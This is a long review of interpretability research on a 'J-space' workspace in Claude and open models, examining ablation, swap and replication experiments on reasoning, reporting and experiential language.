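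The same reasoning makes the survival of MMLU performance more puzzling. MMLU includes questions on mathematics, physics and law that take several steps to answer. If the ablation removes silent multi-step reasoning, accuracy on those questions should fall, unless the model can often find the right option by an easier route. Performance on the odd-one-out task also survives, which is puzzling for a similar reason. To see that "hammer" does not belong with "apple", "pear" and "plum", a model seemingly has to infer the category "fruit", which is not in the list.

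The amount of practice doesn't separate the tasks that survive from those that fail, either. Anthropic suggests that Claude can continue a Spanish passage without the J-space because it has practiced this on enormous amounts of text. But its training data must also contain many translations and summaries, and the ablation badly damages its ability to translate and summarize.

A different pattern fits the tasks better. The five survivors ask the model to choose from a list, make a judgment, or copy words from a passage. In each, the answer is already in the prompt or belongs to a small set of labels. The seven tasks that fall below Haiku 4.5 all ask the model to produce an answer that nobody has supplied. Some of the tasks even form rough pairs:

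| What the tasks share | Choose or copy (survives) | Generate (fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | MMLU | TriviaQA |
| Relations between items | Odd-one-out | Analogy completion |
| Understanding a passage | SQuAD | Summarization |

A plausible explanation for the pattern is that when the correct option is in the prompt, the model only has to recognize that it fits the question. Without options, the model has to recall the answer and keep it available until it writes it, which is close to what the J-space is supposed to do. But the tasks in each pair also differ in difficulty and subject matter, so isolating the effect of format would require testing the same questions in both formats.

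The need to generate text can't fully explain which tasks fail. The ablated model still writes fluent text, and it solves GSM8K problems fairly well when it can write out its reasoning, which requires generating far more text than giving the answer alone.

Dehaene and colleagues mention an experiment that keeps the format fixed. They had proposed adapting a conditioning test in which a subject learns to connect two events separated by a delay, and Jack Lindsey, who supervised the Anthropic project, suggested a version for Claude. The first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", and a varying number of unrelated words separate the two. In preliminary results, the model could still supply the last word after its J-space was ablated if that word directly followed the first, but it was impaired when the gap was longer.

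The model has to generate one word in both conditions, so the difference must come from the gap. This fits the idea that the J-space keeps information available for later use. It could also mean that longer gaps make the task harder, so any damage would appear there first. An equal-sized ablation of other directions would help distinguish these explanations.

The researchers propose that a task needs the J-space when the model has to pass an inferred intermediate to whatever operation the context calls for. They say they don't know how general this is and can't predict whether an arbitrary task will involve the J-space. They also suggest that "automatic" could simply mean "independent of the J-space". That definition is workable, but under it, calling MMLU automatic only restates that it survived the ablation. To explain why it survived, someone would need a description of the task that they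 could write down before running the ablation.

### Descriptions of experience

Besides measuring performance on the fourteen tasks, the researchers looked for changes in how the model writes, using open-ended prompts that asked it to narrate its stream of consciousness. For these prompts, they ablated only the first third of the workspace layers. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in a flatter and more mechanical style, with much less language about sensation and feeling.

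Claude Opus 4.6 made three yes-or-no judgments about each response, and the average of these judgments gave a score for experiential language. The ablation sharply reduced the score in Sonnet 4.5 and in two larger models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did not show the effect, because its responses became incoherent before their style changed.

The controls altered the residual stream by the same amount as the ablation, in the same layers and at the same token positions, but in other directions. Deleting a random direction usually removes very little, so a control that didn't match the amount would be a weak test. The matched controls left the score close to normal, so a general disturbance of that size does not produce the flat style.

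During these narrations, the intact model's J-space often contained words about mental activity. Across the layers that the researchers later ablated, "thinking" was among the ten highest-ranked J-lens words in 58% of readings, "thoughts" in 23% and "feeling" in 17%. These words were much less common among the model's likely next tokens at the same positions, so the J-lens was not just detecting words the model was about to write.

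After an opening exchange that encouraged candid answers, the researchers also asked direct questions, such as what it was like to be the model at that moment. The ablation lowered the score here too, by more than the matched controls did but by less than on the stream-of-consciousness prompts.

The score fell in the same way when the model wrote about other people as when it wrote about itself. The researchers asked it to describe the experience of someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years, or waiting by the phone for news they dreaded. The responses were still detailed and about the person, but they read more like a log of events.

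Opus 4.6 also graded short stories from 0 to 10 for overall craft, with 5 meaning competent but flat. The ablation lowered these grades only slightly, but it clearly reduced the experiential language that the model used without being asked to. The model therefore didn't lose this language because it had become a much worse writer. It could also still write at some length with part of its J-space suppressed. This is consistent with the failure on sonnets, since a story needs no rhyme scheme and the two experiments ablated different ranges of layers.

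A simpler possible explanation is that the ablation just makes the model less likely to use certain words. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* raises this concern about a different experiment, in which the researchers deleted vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" and then scored the text the model wrote. The concern also applies here, since the ablation often deletes the vectors for "thinking" and "feeling", and the graders look for that kind of language. The matched controls do not rule out this explanation, because they do not specifically suppress those words.

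The exemption for likely next tokens makes this explanation less probable, since it should protect "feeling" wherever the intact model is about to write it. But one vector can make many related words more likely, and the ablation applies to text the model has already produced, so a slight shift in vocabulary early in a response could change the tone of the rest. The researchers describe the result as a change in the model's "propensity" to give rich experiential descriptions. That wording fits the evidence, because none of these prompts tested whether the ablated model could still write such a description when told exactly what kind of language to use.

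## Why can one task lose information that another still uses?

The fourteen tasks differ in subject, difficulty and answer format, so it is hard to tell which difference decides whether a task survives ablation. Anthropic's researchers made a cleaner comparison by giving the model the same text each time and changing only what it had to do with one fact about that text. They then altered the fact in the J-space and checked which answers changed.

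### One passage, four tasks

In one experiment the fact was the language of a short prose passage, which was obvious from the text but never named. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes four kinds of task:

- continue the passage
- say whether it switches languages partway through
- name its language
- answer a question that depends on the language, such as the name of a famous author who wrote in it, its word for "hello", or the currency that went with it before the euro

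The researchers swapped the J-lens components for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish. On questions whose answers depend on the language, its answers changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and from the peseta to the franc. Across eight passages, these answers and the language's name followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and language-switch detection hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all four tasks.

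General damage can't easily explain this. It might stop the model from naming the language, but there is no reason to expect it to make the model answer every question as if the passage were French. Naming a language is also no harder than writing fluent prose in it, so the swap did not just disrupt the harder task first.

The detection task is weaker evidence than the continuation task. The researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage, and the model detected the switch with or without the swap. But a swap only exchanges two components. If the J-space contained both "Spanish" and "French" when the model processed the question, it would still contain both after the swap, so a model that relied on it would still identify two languages.

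The result shows that continuation doesn't depend on the J-space content at the question, but continuation may still use the J-space elsewhere. The swap covered only the question, so the passage's tokens kept their original J-space content, and attention heads could have carried "Spanish" forward from them.

### A count the model keeps but does not name

To continue text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters it has used on the current line. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages like this and asked it to continue the text, say how many characters a line contained, or give the first letter of that number.

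For one passage, the model broke its lines at about the right column, and no numbers appeared near the top of the J-lens lists. When the researchers asked for the count, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions in the prompt. When they asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although its answer contained no number.

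The researchers next swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, this time at every position. The reported count changed to 65, one less than an exact substitution would give, and the first letter changed to "S", but the line breaks did not move. The same pattern appeared in eleven passages.

| Task | Is the concept in the J-lens lists? | Does the output follow the swap? |
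|---|---|---|
| Continue the Spanish passage | Yes | No |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | No |
| Name the language | Yes | Yes |
| Name an author, greeting or currency | Yes | Yes |
| Break lines at the right width | Almost never | No |
| Report the character count | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of the count | Yes, most often | Yes |

A task can therefore bypass the J-space in two ways. The concept may be in the J-space without the task using it, as with "Spanish" during continuation, or it may be absent until a question requires it, as with the character count. So someone who reads a model's J-space to find out what the model is doing may see words that have no influence on the output and miss facts that do.

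The swap adds little to the line-break result, because the J-space held almost no numbers to exchange. The stronger evidence is that the model used the count correctly while the J-lens showed no sign of it.

The same thing happens with grammar. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage that needed an adjective, the model supplied "unacceptable", and "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens lists. When they asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Results were similar for verb tense, British spelling and tone, and the model's next word fit the property in every case.

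The J-lens might be bad at detecting such properties, so the researchers also measured them without it. They built probes for four properties, including verb tense and programming language, and removed each probe's J-space component. Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python typically raised "python" in the J-lens by several standard deviations, but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its usual value. Text that had the property moved the probes by three to six standard deviations. A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six, while "past" ranked far down the J-lens list. The model can therefore have the word in its J-space without representing the property, and vice versa.

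### Why a model would keep two versions

*J-Space* interprets the language result as evidence that the model can use the same fact through at least two routes, one for automatic language processing and one for report and flexible reasoning. The swap disrupts only the second.

In his commentary on the research, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, suggests why a model might carry some information along a shared direction and some outside it. In the earlier example of Michael Jordan, many athletes' names might lead to "basketball", and many later computations might use it, so it is efficient to represent the concept along one direction that all these computations share. But if only one circuit produces a concept and only one other circuit uses it, the shared direction is unnecessary.

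The character count fits this account well. While the model is only continuing text, it uses the count only to decide where the line ends. If asked about the count, the model also represents it in the J-space, where other computations can read it. The researchers say they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

In related work, Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model can represent a person's name or traits in one format while the text is discussing that person and in another when the person appeared earlier. The model could use only the first format to answer explicit questions.

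### Naming a concept and avoiding it

Continuing a passage and naming its language require very different outputs, but another experiment used two tasks with much more similar outputs. The researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country the sentence described or a country it did *not* describe.

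Dehaene and Naccache had suggested this kind of test because psychologists use it to separate deliberate control from automatic responses. A person can blurt out a word without being aware of what brought it to mind, but avoiding the word on purpose is thought to require that awareness.

The researchers used 63 items for which the intact model gave the implied word a probability of at least 85% when asked to name it and at most 15% when asked to avoid it. They ablated that word's J-lens vector in either the early workspace layers (38% to 54% of the depth) or the late ones (75% to 92%).

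Ablating the vector in the late layers made the model less likely to say the word, whether it was told to name the word or to avoid it. Ablating it in the early layers barely changed naming but made the model about five times as likely to say the word when it was supposed to avoid it. Suppressing another concept from the same category by the same amount had a much smaller effect, so general disturbance does not explain the failures. The starting probabilities were low, so the model can still avoid the word most of the time after a fivefold rise.

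These results have the form of a double dissociation, with early ablation harming avoidance and late ablation harming naming. The late result follows partly from the scoring, because anything that makes "France" less likely lowers the naming score and raises the avoidance score. The early result is more informative, because avoidance got worse, when it would have improved if the ablation had only made the word less likely. Avoidance seems to depend on the concept being present in the model's early workspace layers.

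The naming result complicates the idea that a model needs the J-space to report a concept it has inferred. The model must infer France before naming it here, yet it can still name it when the "France" vector is ablated across the early workspace layers. Later layers may rebuild the vector from information outside the J-space before the model answers. Whether a task needs the J-space can therefore depend on which layers the researcher ablates.

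### Countries and numbers

If the J-space makes a concept available to many operations, a single swap should change the results of all of them. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in the J-space on prompts that asked for the capital, the language, the continent and the currency, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic argues that the four questions must draw on one shared representation, because a single edit could not have changed all the answers if each relied on a separate copy.

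A larger version of the test gave less consistent results. It had 192 trials covering countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and twelve swaps per question. The swap made the expected new answer rank first in 76 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in 0 of 48. The other 34 successes came from months and, less often, animals. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept.

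Success depended on how strongly the original concept's J-lens vector was present before the swap, which the researchers measured as the cosine similarity between that vector and the residual stream. It was highest for countries and lowest for number words.

The success of the country swaps is surprising because the researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space, and completing "The capital of France is" looks like one-step factual recall. A likely explanation is that swaps and ablations test different things. A swap supplies the wrong country, and the model may use it even if it could have answered without any country in the J-space. An ablation only removes the country, and the model might still work out the answer from the word "France" in the prompt. The same task could then count as flexible by the swap test and automatic by the ablation test. Running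 the ablation on these prompts would show how often the two tests disagree.

The researchers offer two explanations for the failure with numbers. The model may do calculations with small numbers outside the J-space. Or its representations of small numbers may not align with the J-lens vectors for the number words, in which case the swap changed the wrong directions and provides little evidence about where the calculation happens.

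### The arithmetic example

The calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 is relevant to both explanations. As described earlier, swaps suggest that Sonnet 4.5 does the first addition outside the J-space but uses the intermediate results, 21 and 42, from inside it.

The researchers checked that the model calculates with these intermediate results by replacing each in turn with 63. Replacing 42 made the model much more likely to answer 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 made it much more likely to answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7). If the swap had only pushed the model towards a particular output, both replacements should have produced the same answer.

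The other numbers in the sum behave differently. The 2 never appeared in the J-space as a separate concept. The J-lens found "doubled" instead, as if the model had merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). Swapping the final 7 made the corresponding new answer more likely, but not the most likely. The model may represent part of the 7 outside the J-space, or may have merged "+ 7" into an operation with no single-word name.

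Swaps of 21, 42 and the character counts work, so J-lens vectors for numbers can be useful. In all of these successful cases, the model had worked out the number itself. The 4, the 17 and probably the number words in the larger test came directly from the prompt, so the model may be able to use them without first putting them in the J-space. But "France" was also in the prompt, and swapping it worked, so this pattern would have to be specific to numbers.

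The researchers could test this better by finding the directions without the J-lens. They could average the model's activations over many prompts that involve the number three, do the same for five, and swap one average for the other. If the answers to all four questions about the number changed together, the model would have a shared representation of small numbers that the J-lens misses. If different questions needed different directions, calculation with small numbers would look more like a set of separate routines.

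### What would predict the result in advance?

The researchers propose that the model uses the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to an operation set by the context, and bypasses it when the computation is automatic. They chose the language and line-width tasks because this distinction was clear in those cases. They can't use it to predict whether the model will need the J-space for a new task.

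The part about automatic computations is circular if "automatic" means only that a task survived the ablation or the swap. The part about context avoids this problem in principle but is hard to apply. The prompt requires an operation on the character count both when the model has to break lines and when it has to give the count's first letter. We need a reason besides the result of the swap to say that the context sets one operation while the other is a fixed routine.

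The difference may come from practice during training, measured by how often the model performed a particular operation on a particular kind of input. Familiarity with the topic is clearly not enough, because the statement that Paris is the capital of France must be extremely common in training text, yet the answer still changes to match the swap. Researchers could train several small models on the same facts, vary how much each practises one operation, and then run the same swap and ablation on all of them. If practice makes a task automatic, the swap should change fewer answers in the models that practised more. The experiment would also help show whether a well-practised harmful behavior could bypass the J-space.

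Another possible explanation is the number of serial steps, meaning the longest chain of operations in which each needs the previous result. Nanda argues that a computation with several serial steps must store intermediate results somewhere in the residual stream, whereas a one-step computation has none to store. The sum fits this explanation because its first addition takes numbers directly from the prompt and its later steps need earlier results. But the model may not perform the same number of steps as the written problem contains. It merged "× 2" into one operation, and it may have memorized the answers to some two-hop questions. A useful measure would have to count the steps the model performs, for example by finding the layers at which changing each intermediate result affects the answer. In Claude Opus 4.5, changing 21 worked at about 71% of the depth and changing 42 at about 79%.

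Nanda's explanation of shared directions suggests a third measure, the number of different operations that use a concept. Many operations use a country and few use the character count of a line, which matches the results for both. But small numbers have at least as many uses as countries, and every number swap failed. Either this measure is wrong or the J-lens vectors for small numbers are, and the test with averaged activations would help determine which.

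## Has the result been reproduced in other models?

The J-space experiments described so far ran almost entirely on Claude, whose internal activity only Anthropic can alter, so researchers elsewhere use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They have repeated many of the readouts and swaps with mixed success, but there is little independent evidence on ablation. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ablated J-lens vectors in three open models but tested only short factual questions, while Anthropic tested a range of fourteen tasks.

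The available tools partly explain the imbalance. According to *J-Space*, the interpretability site Neuronpedia has published ready-made lenses for dozens of open models, so a readout takes little work. But anyone who wants to repeat the ablation has to implement it from the written description.

### Readouts and swaps in Qwen

Neel Nanda and two researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, received an early draft of Anthropic's paper and tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000. Their results are in the same collection of invited commentaries as the essay by Dehaene and colleagues.

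Swapping the item the model was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction. Telling the model to keep a concept in mind during another task worked moderately well. The multilingual test succeeded for both readouts and swaps, and a test with typos succeeded too. Nanda also counts a word-association test as a success despite its poor scores, because the test accepted only one correct answer and related words ranked far above unrelated ones.

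The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed in Qwen. In Claude, they gave some of the best evidence that the J-space holds plans and intermediate results. Nanda thinks a mistake by his team or the weaker model could explain the failures. On two-hop prompts, swapping the intermediate concept changed some answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better, so swapping the intermediate concept might simply have pushed the model towards a related answer. Nanda suspects his prompts were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related.

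The team also tried one ablation. On ambiguous sentences, the J-lens often listed Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean" or "this sentence". Ablating these directions had little effect. But when the researchers pushed the residual stream away from them while the model answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model missed the pun and praised the egg's nutritional value. Pushing goes further than ablation because it can make the component along a direction negative, so it may compensate for an inaccurate vector. It may also just damage the model, which Nanda doesn't rule out.

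Wang and Reid reimplemented eleven of Anthropic's experiments on the same Qwen model and on two smaller ones, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. Both smaller models are looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing each token.

| Experiment | Claude | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap puts the new item among the model's five likeliest reports | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
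| Swap of the intermediate changes a two-hop answer to match | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Swap of a country, month, animal or number changes the answer to match | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Model names a concept injected into its activations | Most trials | Never | 31% | Never |

Qwen comes close to Claude on all three swaps. Its 52% on two-hop prompts is especially high given that the intact model answered only 57 of the 90 prompts correctly. Nanda's team found a much weaker effect in the same model, but they wrote their own prompts and measured the change in the new answer's probability. At least one of those choices must strongly affect the result.

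Swapping number words also failed in both looped models, as it had in Sonnet 4.5. Neither looped model changed its answer to match in any of 48 swaps. The effect of swap strength differed between models. Doubling it helped in Sonnet 4.5 but cut Ouro's success rate from 38% to 7%.

Some of the evidence that the J-space is selective looks different too. In Sonnet 4.5, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists whether or not the task required naming the language. In Qwen, the language appeared every time the question depended on it and never when it was incidental. When Wang and Reid asked about the number of characters in a line, the count topped the J-lens list in 9% of cases in Qwen and 100% in Ouro. These are readouts, so they don't test the more important finding in Claude, that a swap leaves fluent continuation intact.

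### Ablation in three open models

Wang and Reid ran the ablations only on prompts that the intact model answered correctly, and counted how many answers stayed correct. They first deleted one vector at a time, either the one for the concept the question was about or the one for the answer. Then, at each layer and position, they deleted the ten J-lens vectors that together best reconstructed the residual stream.

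| What the researchers deleted | Qwen (36 prompts) | Ouro (42) | Huginn (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector for the concept in the question | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| The vector for the answer | 53% | 19% | 0% |
| The vector for an unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The ten best-fitting vectors | 64% | 0% | 4% |
| Ten vectors for random words | 97% | 88% | 93% |

In all three models, deleting the relevant vector causes damage that deleting an unrelated one does not. This is good independent evidence that J-lens vectors carry information that other models also use.

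The prompts are probably the ones from the swap experiment with countries, months, animals and numbers, because Ouro and Huginn answered the same number correctly in both experiments. If so, the results help answer the previous section's question of whether a swap and an ablation can disagree about the same task. In Qwen, the swap produced the new answer in 42% of trials, while deleting the concept spoiled only 28% of the correct answers. The swap had the greater effect even though it had to produce one particular answer, while the deletion only had to spoil the old one. Apparently, Qwen can often answer without the concept's vector, but replacing it with another concept's vector can change the answer. Huginn showed the opposite pattern, with 13% for the swap and 39% for the deletion.

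The near-total collapse of Ouro and Huginn under the ten-vector ablation resembles Anthropic's result but may have a simpler explanation. Deleting the answer's vector alone was enough to ruin most of their answers. If that vector was often among the ten, the models may have computed the answer but been unable to output it. Anthropic's procedure guards against this by leaving the vectors for likely outputs in place.

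The size of the ablation could also explain the collapse. Fifty J-lens vectors account for 21.5% of the variance in Ouro's residual stream, 10.2% in Huginn's and 4.3% in Qwen's, and the damage follows the same order. The researchers chose these vectors for their fit but chose the control vectors at random, so the control almost certainly removes less of the residual stream, even though it removes the same number of directions. A control that removed an equal amount would show how much of the damage is general.

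Qwen kept 64% of its answers under the ten-vector ablation, whereas Sonnet 4.5 kept almost none on two-hop prompts. The two results are compatible, since a question that names the country is easier to answer without an intermediate. Wang and Reid's ablation may also have been weaker. It covered layers from about 38% to 75% of Qwen's depth. It also used vectors chosen during a normal run, so it would miss any concept that later layers rebuilt in a different form after the deletion.

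Anthropic's main claim is that the ablation affects some tasks more than others, which can't be reproduced by testing only one kind of question. The missing experiment would apply the same ablation in Qwen to two-hop prompts, multiple-choice questions and ordinary text, while sparing likely outputs, and compare the results with a control ablation of equal size.

### Does it depend on the size of the model?

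Adding J-lens vectors can change the output of quite small models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) covers 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's vector halfway through the model made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tested. The exception, Qwen3-8B, reached 98.7% when the researchers added the vector later in the model. But the J-lens selects vectors for their tendency to make the model output a word, so this result mostly confirms that the method works as designed.

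Changing the outcome of silent reasoning is a harder test. Someone working with a desktop computer and free cloud processors ran it on five small models, using 90 two-hop prompts and swapping the intermediate whenever the model had answered correctly:

| Model | Correct answers | Swaps that changed the answer to match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7 of 90 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 15 of 90 | 0 of 15 |
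| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 8 of 90 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 28 of 90 | 11 of 28 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, before instruction tuning | 37 of 90 | 18 of 37 |

The experimenter concluded that modern pretraining matters more than size or instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The last row shows that instruction tuning isn't necessary. The claim about pretraining is less secure, because GPT-2 (2019) and Qwen3 (2025) differ in training data, architecture and tokenizer, and any of these could be responsible.

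GPT-2's few correct answers may also have come from word associations that didn't use the intermediate, in which case swapping it would have had no effect. The J-lens still found the intermediate in 13 of GPT-2's 22 correct answers, another case of a concept being readable without the answer depending on it. No prompt was answered correctly by all five models, so the comparison also mixes differences between models with differences between prompts. The experiment included no ablations.

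Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to models that process images as well as text. In several model families, their swaps redirected answers to multi-step questions about pictures. The effects were generally larger when Huang and Wang represented a concept with a set of related tokens instead of its name alone, so deleting only the vector for the name may leave much of the concept in place. In one model they followed through training, concepts became readable early, but the model learned to select the one a question required only later. A small or partly trained model may therefore have a readable J-space without using it the way Claude does.

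Smaller models pose an additional problem for ablation. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its descriptions of experience changed, so small models may have only a narrow range of ablation strengths that remove a concept without making the model incoherent.

### Objections that bear on the ablation

Dehaene and colleagues point to two differences between the J-space and the workspace they propose for the human brain, one of which is capacity. People can usually hold three or four items in mind, while the J-space typically has about 25 active vectors, though these seem to represent only a handful of ideas. Deleting ten vectors might remove everything from a workspace that holds a few ideas, but not from a larger one.

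Wang and Reid tried to measure capacity by giving models lists of words. In Qwen, they recovered 0.7 words from the J-lens rankings and 2.0 with gradient pursuit. In Ouro, they recovered 2.4 and 4.9, respectively. They conclude that these figures reflect the limits of the readout, not of the models' memory. So researchers can't yet use such counts to determine how much of a model's J-space an ablation has removed.

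The second difference is recurrence. Loops between brain regions keep information active, whereas a standard transformer passes each token through its layers once. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times. When Wang and Reid deleted the concept's vector throughout the second loop only, all 42 answers stayed correct, because the later loops recomputed the concept. When they deleted ten vectors in the same loop, only 6 did. The first ablation alone would have suggested that the second loop's J-space content was unnecessary.

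Patrick Butlin and three other researchers, writing in the same collection, question whether the J-space is a single system. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they are less sure that these representations share common machinery. Some might serve arithmetic and others creative writing, with little influence on each other. If so, deleting all of them would damage both abilities for unrelated reasons, and the collapse of several tasks at once would be weak evidence for a single bottleneck.

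The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, objects that Anthropic built the ability to report into its measure. The J-lens identifies vectors that make the model likely to say a word, so he finds it unsurprising that they matter for reports and for the reasoning that leads to them. This objection has some force against the fourteen-task result, because most of the tasks the ablated model fails require it to generate an answer. But it doesn't explain why the ablated model does better at mathematics when it writes more.

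Hoel also criticises the boundaries of the workspace layers. Anthropic admits that it chose the late boundary somewhat after the fact. In Sonnet 4.5, the relative arrangement of J-lens vectors stays similar within each of three blocks of layers and changes sharply between blocks. Hoel cites another researcher's plots of open models, which lack these sharp blocks, though he cautions that the plots are not an exact replication. Nanda's team found less clean blocks in Qwen, with two or three overlapping bands where Sonnet 4.5 has a single workspace. The ablation could work without sharp boundaries, but the choice of layers affects how much damage it does, and blurred boundaries make that choice harder to justify in advance.

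Even if another model reproduced the whole contrast between tasks, a different difficulty would remain. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built a tiny language model whose modules can exchange information only through a workspace. One module has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that need both facts, such as "Where is the football?", and by at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one.

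This resembles Anthropic's contrast, but it doesn't show what information the workspace carries. The first module might send the name of the person with the football, leaving the second to look up the location, or it might send the finished answer. He and Wu tested this by replacing the message with one from another story. In the original story, Jeff has the football in the room and Bill is at the hospital. In the other, Bill has it in the kitchen. A model that ignores the new message should answer "room", one that passes on a finished answer should answer "kitchen", and one that looks up Bill's location in the original story should answer "hospital". The model gave the answer expected from a lookup in 97% of cases.

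He and Wu also trained two models that differed only in their training data. One looked up the location and the other passed on a finished answer, yet ablation gave the same result for both. In models with a second route between the modules, ablation made the workspace look almost unnecessary, but replacing the message showed that the models still used it. The comparable evidence in Claude comes from swaps. After "ant" replaced "spider", the model still had to find the number of legs. A replication in another model would therefore need both swaps and ablations on the same prompts.

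## Which other small parts does flexible processing depend on?

The J-lens finds only representations connected with words, but researchers have also searched models for small, important parts using other criteria, such as which attention heads copy text or which directions stay the same when a problem is rewritten from English into mathematical notation. If ablating those parts also harms flexible tasks more than routine prediction, the contrast does not depend on the J-lens. The part closest to the J-space is a set of attention heads that Anthropic chose because they carry J-space content from one token position to another.

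### Broadcast heads

An attention head reads from selected earlier positions and transforms what it reads with a fixed matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this matrix to find heads that relay J-lens vectors. The researchers measured how much each head amplifies J-lens vectors compared with random directions, and whether the output for each vector resembles the original more than it resembles other J-lens vectors. A head that turned "spider" into "ant" would fail the second test even if it amplified both strongly. The researchers ranked the heads in the workspace layers on both measures, gave each head the worse of its two ranks, and kept the best 1%, which they call broadcast heads.

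They then set the outputs of these heads to zero at every token position. As a control, they did the same to five random sets with the same number of heads from the same layers.

| | Broadcast heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token predictions that changed | 5% | 2% |
| Top 25 J-lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the worst-affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Trials in which the model reported an injected concept (54% when intact) | 9% | Slightly above 54% |

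The ablation also lowered the score for experiential language about a third as much as the J-space ablation did, while the control barely changed it.

The researchers chose the heads from their weights alone, so they could not have picked them for their effect on these tasks. With the heads ablated, the model kept only about a sixth of its ability to report an injected concept, but 95% of its next-token predictions stayed the same.

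The injection test is especially likely to show that these heads matter, though, because something has to carry the injected vector from the user's message to the model's reply. The result confirms that the broadcast heads do this, but reporting a concept is simpler than reasoning with it. Running the same ablation on two-hop prompts would show whether the heads also matter when the model has to infer a concept and then use it.

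### Ten directions shared across formats

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for directions that represent a piece of reasoning regardless of how it is written. They took 18 kinds of reasoning, such as modular arithmetic and "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", and wrote three examples of each in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps, for a total of 324 texts. They gave the texts to five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the residual stream at the last token.

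At each layer, Yuan and Su averaged the activations for each kind of reasoning across all formats, which cancels much of what is specific to a format. They then found the ten directions along which the 18 averages differed most, and they call the space these directions span a format-agnostic reasoning subspace. Ten is a very small share of the 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions in these models' residual streams.

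The ten directions separate the kinds of reasoning. A simple classifier trained on one format and tested on another identified the right kind 53–72% of the time using only these directions, compared with 33–60% using the full activation and 5.6% by chance.

The ablation gives much weaker evidence that the models reason with these directions. When Yuan and Su removed them, the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities was between 0.05 and 0.43, where zero means no change. Removing five directions that represent the format instead gave 0.70 to 2.02. In the four newer models, this effect was 14 to 21 times as large as the effect of removing the reasoning directions.

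Anthropic found that ablating the J-space did little damage to ordinary prediction but made performance on a reasoning task collapse. Yuan and Su's ablation of ten directions also did little damage to ordinary prediction, but they give no task scores for it. Their texts also contain the conclusions, so a model could read these without doing the reasoning. The ten directions may just represent the topic.

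Yuan and Su rely more on a second experiment, in which they replaced the ten-dimensional part of one text's activation with the corresponding part from a text that used the same kind of reasoning in another format. On average, 90–96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, compared with 60–74% when they replaced the ten directions with the most variance. They conclude that the reasoning directions are interchangeable between formats. But replacing ten random directions left about 99% of the tokens unchanged, so high overlap can also mean that the directions hardly affect the output. Overlap was lowest in GPT-2 XL, where removing the reasoning directions had the largest effect, and highest in Mistral-7B, where removing them had the smallest. Inserting the part from a different kind of reasoning would be a better test, because the output should then change in a predictable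 way.

The statistics also seem to contain an error, since each of the five scores is above the upper end of its 95% confidence interval.

### The synergistic core

Two sources of information are redundant if each gives the same information on its own, like two thermometers in one room. They are synergistic if they give some information only together. For example, if a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, you can tell whether it is on by looking at both switches, but looking at only one doesn't help.

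In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues applied this distinction to attention heads. They had models write 100-token responses to varied prompts and recorded the size of each head's output at every token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much of the information about the pair's next values was synergistic and how much was redundant. They then averaged these figures over each head's pairs and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains that they worked with pairs because fully analysing all heads at once is intractable.

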